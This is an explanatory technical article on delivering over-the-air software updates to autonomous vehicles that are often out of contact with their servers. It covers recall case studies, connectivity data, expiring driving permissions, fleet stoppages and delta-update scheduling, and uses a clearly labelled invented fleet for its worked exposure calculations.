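# Over-the-air software updates for autonomous vehicles that are intermittently disconnected from their servers

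## On-board computers, software releases and lost connections

An over-the-air software update is a change to a vehicle's software that arrives by radio, through a cellular network, Wi-Fi or a satellite. In the older method, the owner brings the car to a service centre, where a mechanic loads the new software with dedicated tools. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019) call this a local update in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*.

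Autonomous vehicles, which drive themselves on certain roads and in certain conditions, rely on wireless updates more than other cars do. Software does the driving, so a fault in it can cause a crash. The same fault is usually in every vehicle of the fleet, so the operator wants to repair them all quickly. But a vehicle can receive an update only while it can exchange data with its update server, the computer that stores new software and records which software each vehicle runs. A vehicle that currently cannot do so is called disconnected, though it may still be driving. For example, a truck at a mine without cellular coverage can work for weeks on software that its maker has already corrected.

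### The computers and what they run

A modern car contains dozens of on-board computers, called electronic control units (ECUs). One runs the engine, another the brakes, another the window lifters, and each has its own software. Halder and colleagues point out that an engine controller has little memory while the computer for autonomous driving needs plenty, and that security capabilities also vary. An update method that suits the most capable ECU in a car may demand too much of the least capable.

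*Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment* (Bhattacharjee and Shi, 2025) describes the chain of programs that drives the vehicle. Perception software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the surroundings. Prediction software estimates what nearby road users will do next. A planner then chooses the vehicle's path, and control software converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. The article gives figures of 80 to 100 million lines of code for a connected car and perhaps 250 to 300 million for a fully self-driving prototype. Those figures come from a memory-chip maker, so they are best taken as orders of magnitude.

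Updating such a machine is delicate because its programs depend closely on one another. Bhattacharjee and Shi give the example of a new neural network for classifying pedestrians, which may change the timing of messages to the planner. The planner may then choose a different path, even though its own software has not changed. Or a new planner may send messages in a format that the old brake software does not support. A car may be unfit to drive if one of its computers fails to update properly, whereas a failed update to one application on a telephone barely affects the rest.

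### What a release contains

The useful unit is therefore the release, a set of software and data that engineers have tested together and that one vehicle should run together. Bhattacharjee and Shi name five kinds of content.

- **Code** is the ordinary program of each on-board computer. It travels as an image, the file that holds the new software for one computer.
- **Models** are the neural networks that recognise objects or predict movement. Engineers train them on data, and a small change in training can alter behaviour across many situations.
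- **Maps** for autonomous driving record lanes, signals and road edges in much finer detail than a navigation map does.
- **Calibrations** are the numbers that relate a sensor's raw readings to the world, such as the exact angle at which a camera sits on the roof.
- **Policies** are rules and settings that govern how, where and when the vehicle may drive. They include the limits of its operating domain, the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself.

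Mixing old and new parts can be unsafe even when each part works. For example, a new planner may need a kind of map entry that the old map lacks. The two authors would therefore tie all five kinds of part to one release and install them as a single transaction. A fleet usually includes several model years with different sensors, so the operator must assemble a matching package for each build.

A safety fix can be made without new driving code. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, describes an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. That same day, Waymo updated the maps and set weather-related operating limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles, which kept them away from fast roads at risk of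 flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

A vehicle has to visit a depot if a fix requires engineers to realign a sensor or recalibrate it with workshop equipment, because this work cannot be done over the air. Bhattacharjee and Shi cite Waymo's 2025 recall of about 1,200 vehicles that could misjudge chains and gates. The remedy combined a software patch with a map update, and Waymo applied both in its central garage to keep sensors and software synchronized.

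### The steps of an update

An update passes through eight steps. Only three of them need an exchange between the vehicle and a server.

| Step | What happens | Does the vehicle need a server? |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Engineers assemble the release and test it | No; the vehicle has no part in it yet |
| Sign | The manufacturer adds digital signatures, which expose forged or altered files | No |
| Offer | The server sends notice of a release that fits the vehicle's hardware | Yes |
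| Download | The vehicle fetches the files, in one session or several | Yes, though a local server or a portable drive can stand in |
| Verify | The vehicle checks the signatures and the fit with its hardware | No, with one reservation |
| Install | Each on-board computer writes its image to storage | No |
| Activate | The vehicle starts to run the new software | No |
| Report | The vehicle sends the result to the server | Yes |

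Inside the vehicle, one computer usually acts as the gateway. In the sequence that Halder and colleagues describe, the telematics control unit, which holds the cellular modem, downloads and verifies the package, then passes each part to the computer that will install it. The reservation in the table is that a vehicle can check a signature while disconnected, but a genuine signature does not rule out the manufacturer having since issued a newer version.

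For installation and activation, the vehicle should be safely parked with enough battery charge and no passengers. Many computers have two storage slots and can write the new version into one while they run the old version from the other, so days may pass between download and activation. In Bhattacharjee and Shi's procedure, before activation the vehicle works out which parts of the update suit its hardware, checks power and free storage, and runs quick tests of interfaces and response times. The vehicle returns to its previous software if a test fails or if measurements after activation cross a threshold. When the vehicle is disconnected, the check after activation works only if the vehicle compares the measurements with the threshold itself. If it has to send them to a server and wait for a decision, it stays on the new software even if that software is faulty.

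Because of this order of steps, the operator's records also lag behind the fleet. Suppose a truck downloads a release at the edge of a mine, drives back out of coverage and activates the release that night. The truck has the fix, but the server will list it as unrepaired until the next contact. The server's entry would be the same if the installation had failed.

### Why vehicles lose contact, and for how long

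Causes of disconnection differ mainly in how long they last, and the length decides which of the eight steps suffer.

The shortest gaps last from seconds to minutes. Tunnels cause them, and turning a street corner can interrupt a satellite link. *Towards Reliable Connectivity* (2025) tested two satellite networks, OneWeb and Starlink, by driving receivers through a city. Both links had delays below 100 milliseconds until the vehicle made a 90-degree turn. OneWeb then dropped out for more than 20 seconds and Starlink for about a second at a time, while the cellular links held steady along the urban route. Satellites are more promising in the countryside, where cellular coverage has gaps. *Multi-Connectivity Solutions for Rural Areas* (2024) measured two cellular operators along a rural route and concluded that a single operator might not provide continuous service. Gaps of this length do little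 harm to an update if the download can resume where it broke off.

Regional outages last for hours. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out both traffic signals and cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A fault at the company can also disconnect vehicles. In 2022 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes in May and with nearly 60 vehicles for 90 minutes in June, according to *When Self-Driving Cars Won’t Drive*. Outages like these disconnect many vehicles at once, and the vehicles may all request the same download when they reconnect together.

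Parked vehicles can be disconnected for days. Halder and colleagues mention people who drive mainly on holidays and spend the working week with their car parked underground, where communication is close to impossible. Old software does no harm while the car is parked, but it becomes a risk on the next trip, which may begin before the car has had time to download an update.

A vehicle at a remote work site or in storage can go weeks or months without connecting to its server. The two situations call for different responses, because a haul truck in a pit may drive all day, every day on faulty software, while a vehicle in a warehouse stays parked. An operator who has only the date of last contact cannot tell which situation applies and needs another record, such as a storage log or the site's dispatch data.

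Finally, some vehicles never connect to an outside server because they work on a network that its owner has deliberately isolated. Each update still requires an offer, a download and a report, so somebody brings the release in, on a portable drive or through a local server, and takes the results out.

### Updates and remote assistance use different links

Press accounts of "disconnected" robotaxis are usually about the vehicle's link to remote staff, not software updates. Most robotaxi companies have staff who can help a vehicle from a distance. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates remote assistance, in which the operator gives high-level commands, from remote control, in which the operator directly controls the wheels, brake and accelerator. In the accompanying demonstration, an operator drove a car from about 150 km away over a dedicated 5G network.

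Remote control requires sending the picture, processing it and returning a command in well under 100 milliseconds, according to vehicle engineer Chris Borroni-Bird in Mobility Engineering's *Connectivity Solutions for AVs*. He also wants an emergency stop ready at all times in case the link fails. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) treats this sudden stop as a neglected hazard and simulates how the driver of the following car would brake. Remote assistance tolerates somewhat more delay, but losing it still disrupts traffic. Waymo said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that its vehicles successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the San Francisco power cut, but a spike in requests for human confirmation led to delays and congestion. The failed cellular network added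 to the congestion, according to Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026).

An update link has almost the opposite requirements. It must carry a lot of data, often gigabytes, but the transfer can pause for an hour without harm. If the link fails, the vehicle keeps running the software it already has. One modem may serve both the update link and the link to remote staff, and a power cut can disable both. Either link can also fail alone. A weak signal may be enough for a brief exchange with remote staff but not for downloading a new set of neural networks, and staff can still respond to a vehicle's request when the update server is down.

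### How often cars are in contact

The largest public measurement of car connections is now old. In *Connected cars in cellular network* (2017), Andrade, Byers and colleagues at the telephone company AT&T followed a random sample of one million cars from a single manufacturer for 90 days. They used the network's records of more than 1.1 billion radio connections, which included times and places but not the amount of data sent.

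According to the network's records, cars were connected for an average of 8% of the period, or about 1.9 hours a day. This figure includes some false connection time, because certain modems failed to disconnect properly and appeared to stay connected for long stretches. The researchers therefore capped each connection to a single radio cell at 600 seconds, which lowered the average to 4%, or about one hour a day. They described the cap as a conservative choice made without detailed knowledge of each modem, so it is better to treat the two figures as a range than to take 4% as the correct value.

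Averages over time don't show which cars are missing, and the missing cars matter more for safety fixes. On an average day, 76% of the million cars appeared on the network, ranging from 67% on Sundays to about 80% on Wednesdays. Over the 90 days, 2.2% of the cars (22,000) appeared on 10 days or fewer, and 9.9% (99,000) appeared on 30 days or fewer.

These numbers don't apply directly to driverless fleets. People drove the cars, mostly for their own errands and commutes, and the cars could normally connect only with the engine running, so they were usually disconnected when parked. A robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and returns to a depot where the operator can provide a good network, so the 2017 figures probably understate its contact time. They may greatly overstate the contact time of a vehicle at a remote mine.

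A second difficulty is that the AT&T figures measure how long cars used the network, not how long they could have used it. A cellular modem drops its radio connection 10 to 12 seconds after it has nothing left to send or receive, so a car with a perfect signal and no traffic counts as absent. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Modeling Control-Plane Traffic for Mobile Core Network*, measured active connections and network registration separately for 9,308 connected cars on a large US network during one week in June 2022. The cars had an active connection for 7.2% of the time but were registered with the network for 97.3% of it. A registered modem that sits idle can open a connection when there is something to transfer. Cars are not driven for 97% of the week, so many of these must have stayed registered while parked, which the cars of 2017 normally could not do. The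 7.2% is close to AT&T's 8% and is an equally poor measure of the time available for an update. A one-week trace is also too short to show how many cars lose contact with the network for a month.

A European study supports this, although its sample favours well-connected cars. In *Energy-Efficient Task Computation at the Edge for Vehicular Services*, Parastar, Caso and colleagues (2025) analysed about 60,000 cars on a major operator's network over three weekdays in May 2024 and found a median of roughly 21 hours of connection a day. They included only cars that were on the network every day from 8 in the morning to 8 in the evening, because they wanted stable subjects for a study of computing tasks. This filter excludes the cars that are hard to update, so the median shows how long well-connected cars can stay online but not how common such cars are.

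No operator of robotaxis, driverless trucks or mining vehicles appears to have published comparable figures. The nearest substitute is the time a real fix took. In June 2026 Waymo had to correct software that could take its vehicles into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which lists 3,871 affected vehicles, Waymo began updating on 16 June, and every vehicle capable of driverless operation had the new software by 29 June. Thirteen days is a useful benchmark for a fleet that one company owns and runs in cities, but it does not measure connectivity, because the dates do not separate time spent waiting for a connection or a free depot slot from any delay Waymo chose in rolling out the release. The map and weather limits of April reached a fleet of nearly the same size within a day, so lack of contact is unlikely to explain most of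 the thirteen days.

### The example fleet

Because real figures are scarce, the worked examples in later sections use an invented fleet of 1,000 autonomous vehicles that each drive 200 km a day. 700 of them connect to the update server every night, 200 connect once a week, and 100 connect once every 30 days. All of them keep driving between connections, and none is in storage or on an isolated network.

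A daily distance of 200 km is realistic for a busy robotaxi service. Waymo (2026) reported more than 4 million miles of driving a week in June. Divided among the 3,871 vehicles in that month's recall, this is about 240 km per vehicle per day, or somewhat less if the recall did not cover the whole fleet. At 200 km a day, a vehicle in the nightly group drives 200 km between contacts, one in the weekly group 1,400 km, and one in the monthly group 6,000 km.

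If the weekly and monthly contacts are spread evenly over the calendar, about 29 weekly vehicles and 3 monthly ones connect on any given day. With the 700 nightly vehicles, that makes 732, or 73% of the fleet, close to the 76% that Andrade and colleagues saw on an average day. But the invented fleet has a larger share of vehicles that rarely connect than ordinary American traffic had in 2017. Over 90 days, a weekly vehicle makes contact on about 13 days and a monthly one on 3, so 10% of the fleet connects on 10 days or fewer, against 2.2% of the AT&T cars. We would expect this difference if some of the fleet's vehicles work far from towns.

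A release that goes out today can reach 732 vehicles within a day, about 923 within a week and all 1,000 only after 30 days. These figures are upper limits because they assume that every contact lasts long enough for the whole download. A vehicle that connects once a month, downloads the release on day 30 and activates it after leaving coverage will not report the result until day 60.

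## Judging how urgent a fix is and limiting vehicles that lack it

When engineers find a dangerous fault, the operator has to decide what each vehicle may do until it has the fix. The operator can let the vehicle keep driving as before, which makes sense if the fault seldom leads to danger. The operator can also stop the vehicle from driving altogether, or narrow its operating domain to exclude the conditions in which the fault matters, such as freeway driving. The decision is harder when a vehicle is disconnected, because an order to stop or to avoid freeways normally travels over the same link as the fix.

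### How far vehicles drive before the fix arrives

A rough measure of urgency is the distance the fleet will still drive on the faulty software, multiplied by the number of dangerous events the fault causes per kilometre. Suppose a fault in the example fleet causes one dangerous event per million kilometres, and the fix is ready today. Today falls at a random point between a vehicle's last contact and its next one, so on average the vehicle waits half that interval for the fix.

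| Group | Vehicles | Average wait | Distance driven before the fix | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly contact | 700 | 0.5 days | 70,000 km | 14% |
| Weekly contact | 200 | 3.5 days | 140,000 km | 27% |
| Monthly contact | 100 | 15 days | 300,000 km | 59% |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 2.55 days | 510,000 km | 100% |

The operator should expect 0.51 dangerous events, which means about a 40% chance of at least one. The monthly vehicles make up 10% of the fleet but account for 59% of the exposure. Even if the operator could update all the others instantly, 300,000 of the 510,000 km would remain.

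The table starts on the day the fix is ready, but engineers may need weeks to produce it. The fleet drives 200,000 km a day, so two and a half days of engineering add about as much exposure as all the waiting for contact. If the fix takes 30 days and the vehicles are unrestricted meanwhile, total exposure is 6.51 million km, with about 6.5 dangerous events. If the operator instead issues a restriction on the first day that keeps vehicles out of the dangerous situation until they have the fix, each vehicle receives it at its next contact and total exposure falls to 510,000 km. Unless the fix is nearly finished, a prompt restriction therefore reduces exposure more than a faster download would.

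The event rate is the least reliable number in this calculation. Operators often have to act after a single event, and the 95% confidence interval for one event in a million km runs from one per 40 million km to more than five per million km. The calculation also treats all events alike, though bumping into a gate is much less serious than driving at speed through a site where people are working. Risk also varies between vehicles, which an average rate doesn't show. A fault in the response to school buses is irrelevant to a haul truck in a mine, and an operator who knows where its disconnected vehicles work may find that few of them can encounter the dangerous situation.

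### What Waymo and Zoox did

Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, have described several such decisions in recall filings. A recall here is a formal safety notice to NHTSA, and a company may file one after its vehicles have received the fix.

| Fault | Vehicles | First known events | Interim restriction | Fix installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: chains and gates | 1,212 | December 2022 | None mentioned | 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
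| Waymo: stopped school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None mentioned | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Waymo: flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | In development on 6 May 2026 |
| Waymo: freeway construction | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | After the April events, and again after 18 May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Zoox: heavy smoke | 105 | 20 June 2026 | Probably 7 or 8 July 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
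| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | November 2026 | In development on 30 November 2026 |

Waymo apparently let its vehicles keep driving normally in the two oldest cases. NHTSA had asked the company about seven collisions with chains and gates between December 2022 and April 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo later reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, when the company was still rolling out the corrected release. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), every vehicle had that release by 26 December, but Waymo decided on the recall only on 1 May 2025, to meet its reporting duties. A recall's date is therefore a poor guide to how urgent the fault was or when the danger ended.

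Waymo introduced the school bus fault in its software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. Vehicles that had stopped for a school bus sometimes concluded that they were in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September. On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix outside the normal release schedule, and installation ran from 5 to 17 November. Police issued 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November, and there were no collisions.

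When Waymo's Safety Board decided on that recall, it considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. The comparison is reasonable if the riders would otherwise have travelled in cars driven by people. It doesn't settle whether the vehicles should have avoided streets near schools at the start and end of the school day, a small restriction that might have removed much of the risk. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo announced the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An operator that lifts a restriction as soon as a vehicle has the fix assumes that the fix works.

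After the flood event, Waymo limited its vehicles only at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, so most driving could continue.

The freeway case has the fullest timeline. One Waymo vehicle on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make its vehicles more aware of closures, but on 18 May seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area still drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo's committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's amended filing with NHTSA dates the gradual return to freeways to 25 June, four days before the last vehicle had the new software. The company does not state whether only updated vehicles returned early. It suspended only freeway driving in the meantime, and ABC7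 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that the rest of the service was running as normal.

Similar behaviour returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, but no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). From 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways because they kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). At the end of November it was still working on a remedy.

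Zoox's case rests on one event on 20 June 2026, when an empty vehicle drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped, then backed out under remote guidance. Zoox added an interim measure to keep vehicles away from active fires, but its two filings describe the timing differently. Zoox's 8 July version, which NHTSA has published, lists the measure among the steps of an investigation that ran from 22 June to 8 July. The amended version, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), puts it after the recall decision of 7 July. Both can be true only if the measure began on 7 or 8 July, more than two weeks after the event. The new software followed on 15 July, so the restriction would have protected the public for about a week.

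In the freeway case, Waymo restricted its vehicles a day after the May events and began installing the fix 28 days later. Companies can use such restrictions because they own these vehicles and are in frequent contact with them. A vehicle that lost contact for a month from 17 May could have kept using freeways for nearly all of that time.

### Driving permissions that expire

An operator can limit a vehicle it cannot reach only by giving the instruction in advance. A driving permission is a signed authorisation that the vehicle renews at each contact. If the permission expires before the next contact, the vehicle stops or restricts its own driving without a message from the server. Waymo and Zoox mention no such permissions in these filings. The figures below are calculated for the example fleet, not measured.

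Suppose every permission lasts seven days. A monthly vehicle drives for 7 days after each contact and stands idle for the other 23, or 77% of the time. If a fix comes out at a random moment, the vehicle has already stopped in 23 cases out of 30, and otherwise has an average of 3.5 days of driving left. Its average exposure is 7/30 × 3.5 days, or 0.82 days. At 200 km a day, the 100 monthly vehicles drive a total of about 16,000 km on the faulty version instead of 300,000.

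In general, a vehicle that makes contact every *T* days, with a permission lasting *L* days, drives on a faulty version for an average of *L*²/2*T* days and stands idle for a share 1 − *L*/*T* of its time, if *L* is no longer than *T*. Because exposure is proportional to the square of *L* and driving time only to *L*, the mildest limits remove the most exposure for each day of driving lost. A 21-day permission halves the exposure of the monthly vehicles and idles them for 30% of the time, while going from 14 days to 7 idles them for another 23% of the time and removes only 49,000 km of exposure.

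The seven-day rule also idles vehicles when there is no fault. Over a year, the monthly group would lose about 5.6 million km of driving. If one fault of the assumed kind appears in that year, the rule prevents 0.28 dangerous events. That is a lot of lost driving for an ordinary fault. It may be acceptable if the vehicles carry passengers in a city and an event could kill someone, but it is hard to justify for trucks on a closed site with nobody nearby.

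For vehicles that connect once a week, a seven-day permission expires just as the next contact is due, so a vehicle that connects a day late stands idle for that day. Extending the permission to eight or nine days would avoid most of these stops without changing the weekly group's exposure.

The calculation also assumes that a stopped vehicle still makes contact on day 30. A truck that normally reconnects by driving to the edge of the mine cannot do that if its permission has run out. The operator should either allow a slow trip to a known contact point or send somebody with a new permission on a portable drive. The vehicle also needs a reliable clock, since setting the clock back would extend the permission.

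### Limits short of a stop

When a permission expires, the vehicle can switch to a smaller operating domain instead of stopping. The benefit depends on how well the domain's limits match the fault. Suppose, for illustration, that the smaller domain removes 80% of the danger per kilometre and vehicles still drive 200 km a day. The table converts the remaining danger into the equivalent distance at full risk.

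| Rule for the 100 monthly vehicles | Equivalent exposure | Time idle |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 300,000 km | 0% |
| Stop after 21 days | 147,000 km | 30% |
| Stop after 14 days | 65,000 km | 53% |
| Stop after 7 days | 16,000 km | 77% |
| Reduced domain after 7 days | 73,000 km | 0% |
| Reduced domain after 7 days, stop after 21 | 42,000 km | 30% |

On these assumptions, limiting vehicles to a reduced domain after a week protects nearly as well as stopping them completely after two weeks, and it doesn't take any vehicle out of service. If the limits removed only 20% of the danger, the equivalent exposure would be 243,000 km, and the operator would gain little.

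Lower speed is the obvious general limit, and it helps when a fault makes a vehicle detect obstacles late. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts it to about a quarter. Lower speed doesn't help when a vehicle detects a hazard but makes the wrong decision. In the first school bus event, the Waymo vehicle had slowed to 5 mph before it drove on, and in the flood, a Waymo vehicle entered the water at reduced speed. A slow vehicle on a freeway can also endanger the traffic behind it.

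Restricting which roads a vehicle can use can remove a danger completely, as the freeway restriction did, but only if someone knows which roads to exclude. Designers have to choose a default limit before anyone has discovered the fault. A freeway ban is useless for a truck that never leaves a quarry, where a ban on driving near pedestrians might be much more useful. Each site therefore needs its own default, and the vehicle still has to receive a message to apply any limit aimed at a particular fault.

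### Sending the restriction without the update

Such a message can fit in roughly 100 bytes if the vehicle already stores several sets of limits. The operator then has to send only the number of the faulty release, the number of the set of limits to apply, a serial number that lets the vehicle recognize old messages, and a digital signature. A satellite or radio link that carries 1,000 bits a second would deliver this message in about a second but would take 185 days to deliver a 2-gigabyte release.

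If the message reached the 100 monthly vehicles after half a day on average, and the limits removed the danger, the vehicles would drive only 10,000 km at full risk. That is less than under the seven-day permission, and they would lose no working time unless a fault appeared. If one did, they would stay restricted until the full fix arrived, on average 15 days after its release. The operator could shorten that period by sending a technician first to the vehicles whose restriction costs the most.

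The message will not reach every vehicle. A truck underground receives no satellite signal, steep pit walls may hide part of the sky, and an antenna can break. If 10 of the 100 vehicles miss the message, together they drive 30,000 km before their next contact, about three quarters of the group's remaining 39,000 km. With a one-way broadcast, the operator does not learn which vehicles missed the message. A vehicle that receives nothing cannot distinguish a blocked signal from the operator having sent no message.

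Combining the message with a permission solves much of this problem. The operator broadcasts a short signed notice every day that either imposes limits or confirms that none apply, and each confirmation renews the permission. A vehicle that connects monthly can then drive all month on a seven-day permission if its receiver works. Only a vehicle that has received no notice for a week restricts itself. The operator pays for a second receiver in every remote vehicle but avoids most of the 77% idle time.

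### When many vehicles stop at once

A message or expiry date that can stop one vehicle can also stop the whole fleet, and large numbers of driverless vehicles stopped in traffic are themselves dangerous. Two well-known stoppages illustrate this, although neither appears to have involved a software update.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and cellular networks at the same time. Waymo's vehicles could cross junctions where the signals were out, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe. So many requests came in at once that vehicles waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo's explanation suggests that a backlog in remote assistance, rather than new driving software, caused the delays.

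The stoppage in Wuhan was more dangerous. At 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis began stopping on main roads and elevated expressways, some in fast lanes, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The Express Tribune (2026), citing Reuters, describes a video in which a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more. Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passengers waited for hours. Police reported no injuries.

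A lost connection is the most likely cause, but this is less certain than many retellings suggest. Police spoke only of a system failure. According to EVMagz, Apollo Go's customer service blamed network abnormalities when Baidu had made no official statement. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news article published a hundred days later, gives a fuller explanation but cites no official finding. It says the vehicles lost contact with the company's cloud servers and their software responded with a "minimum-risk" manoeuvre, stopping where they were. None of these accounts mentions a failed update or an expired permission.

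The same article describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and got no effective help from the emergency button or in-car telephone. Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan and had not resumed it by 9 July. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China also suspended new robotaxi licences and prevented companies from enlarging their fleets. A draft mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a vehicle to handle unstable communications or a failure of remote assistance with its on-board systems.

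The expiry of a driving permission should never halt a vehicle in the middle of a trip. Suppose all 1,000 vehicles of the example fleet are on the road and each needs another 10 km to finish its trip. At one dangerous event per million km, those 10,000 km would lead to 0.01 expected events. Stopping all the vehicles on the spot is worse if more than one stop in 100,000 leads to a dangerous event. In Wuhan, around 100 stops led to several collisions, if the Chinese account is right. At the assumed fault rate, the vehicles should therefore finish their trips and refuse new ones. If the fault caused an event every 1,000 km, the same distance would lead to 10 expected events, and each vehicle should pull off the road at the nearest safe place rather than stop in its lane.

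The vehicle can apply this rule without a connection. Before each trip, it adds a margin for delays to the planned arrival time and stays parked if the result is later than the permission's expiry time. If a delay on the road exceeds the margin, the vehicle makes a short trip to a parking place under reduced limits.

Staggered expiry protects the fleet against a failure at the company itself. The 700 nightly vehicles renew their permissions within the same few hours, so if the server that signs permissions then broke down, a uniform seven-day limit would stop all 700 on the same night a week later. If the operator instead gives each vehicle a random limit between five and nine days, the first vehicles stop after five days and about 175 more stop on each of the next four days. Staff see the problem while most of the fleet is still running, and can repair the server or distribute extensions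 by another route. The average limit is still seven days, and the exposure of the monthly vehicles rises by less than 3%.

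## Scheduling downloads and installation around short connections

A restriction or an expiring permission limits what a vehicle may do while it waits for a fix. How long it waits depends on when it can download the release, install it and activate it. These steps need different conditions, so it makes sense to schedule them separately.

| Step | Link | Storage | State of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
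| Download | Needed, though it may break if the transfer can resume | Room for the package | Any, including driving with passengers |
| Installation | Not needed | A free slot for each new image, or the old image's space | Parked, with enough charge to finish; computers with two slots can also write during a drive |
| Activation | Not needed | The old version, in case the new one fails | Parked and empty for long enough to restart and run tests |

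A truck may have a signal for one hour a day on a haul road and spend each night in a shed without one. An update procedure that requires the truck to be parked and connected at the same time will never start. If the truck instead downloads the update on the road and installs it in the shed, it gets the fix within days.

Robotaxis usually install updates at night or while they charge at a depot. Bhattacharjee and Shi point out that a shortage of garage space or chargers can then limit how fast the whole update proceeds, even when the network is good.

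### Download times and broken connections

*ScalOTA* (Shoker, Alves and Esteves-Verissimo, 2023) assumes a cellular link of 5 megabits per second (Mbit/s). At that rate, a 10-gigabyte (GB) release takes about 4.4 hours to download. A vehicle that is connected for one hour a day receives 2.25 GB a day and finishes on the fifth day if it can resume the download after each break. If it has to start again each time, it never finishes.

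To resume a download, the vehicle must keep the data it has already received and check that it is intact. The usual method is to split the file into pieces, each with its own checksum, so that the vehicle loses at most one piece when the connection drops. A 50 MB piece takes 80 seconds to download at 5 Mbit/s. If a typical connection lasts only 20 seconds, pieces must be smaller than 12.5 MB to arrive whole before it ends.

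The exposure figures in the previous section are for vehicles that can finish the whole download in one contact. If every contact in the example fleet instead lasts one hour at 5 Mbit/s, each vehicle needs five.

| Group | Average wait if one contact is enough | Average wait with five contacts | Distance driven before the fix, with five contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly contact (700) | 0.5 days | 4.5 days | 630,000 km |
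| Weekly contact (200) | 3.5 days | 31.5 days | 1,260,000 km |
| Monthly contact (100) | 15 days | 135 days | 2,700,000 km |
| Whole fleet | 2.55 days | 23 days | 4,590,000 km |

Total exposure is nine times the earlier 510,000 km, so at one dangerous event per million kilometres, the operator should expect 4.6 events instead of 0.5. The cheapest remedy may be to keep rarely connected vehicles in coverage for longer. A truck that connects monthly gets the fix 120 days earlier if it stays at its contact point for 4.5 hours instead of one.

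A release can also become obsolete before a truck finishes downloading it, for example if the download takes five months and the operator publishes a new release every month. The server can let the truck keep every piece that is identical in the newer release. Otherwise, the operator may do better to let the truck finish downloading the older release, provided it contains the safety fix.

### Delta updates

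A delta update contains only the differences between an old version and the new one. A 600 MB delta for this release would download in 16 minutes at 5 Mbit/s. That fits into a single one-hour contact, so the fleet's exposure would return to 510,000 km.

The delta works only on the exact version it was computed from. Much of it consists of instructions to copy blocks of the old file to specific places in the new one, and applying those instructions to a different version produces a corrupt file. The vehicle therefore has to check the finished image against the signed metadata before using it.

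Vehicles that have been disconnected for a long time are the least likely to have the expected software version. They may have missed several releases, or a workshop may have replaced one of their computers with a part that came with other software. Under Uptane, an open standard for secure vehicle updates, the vehicle first sends the server a manifest of its installed versions. Uptane's deployment guidance describes two ways for the server to respond. It can compute a delta on demand for exactly those versions, which keeps downloads small but repeats the same work when many vehicles start from the same version. Or it can choose from deltas that engineers prepared in advance, which saves computing but requires them to guess which old versions are still in use.

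Both methods depend on an up-to-date report of the truck's software version. If the server's records are out of date, a technician may load a portable drive with a delta for a version that the truck replaced two weeks ago, so the drive should also carry the full release.

For a vehicle that is several releases behind, the operator can send a chain of deltas, each leading from one release to the next. The vehicle builds the intermediate versions in storage and never drives using them. If each delta is 600 MB, a vehicle six releases behind must download 3.6 GB, which takes 1.6 hours at 5 Mbit/s. Once a vehicle is seventeen releases behind, the chain is larger than the full release.

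If a computer has room for only one copy of its software, the size of a delta also depends on the order in which the computer overwrites its old blocks. Suppose new block 7 is identical to old block 3. The computer can copy old block 3 to block 7, but only before it overwrites block 3. Otherwise it must keep a spare copy of block 3 in memory or download the contents again.

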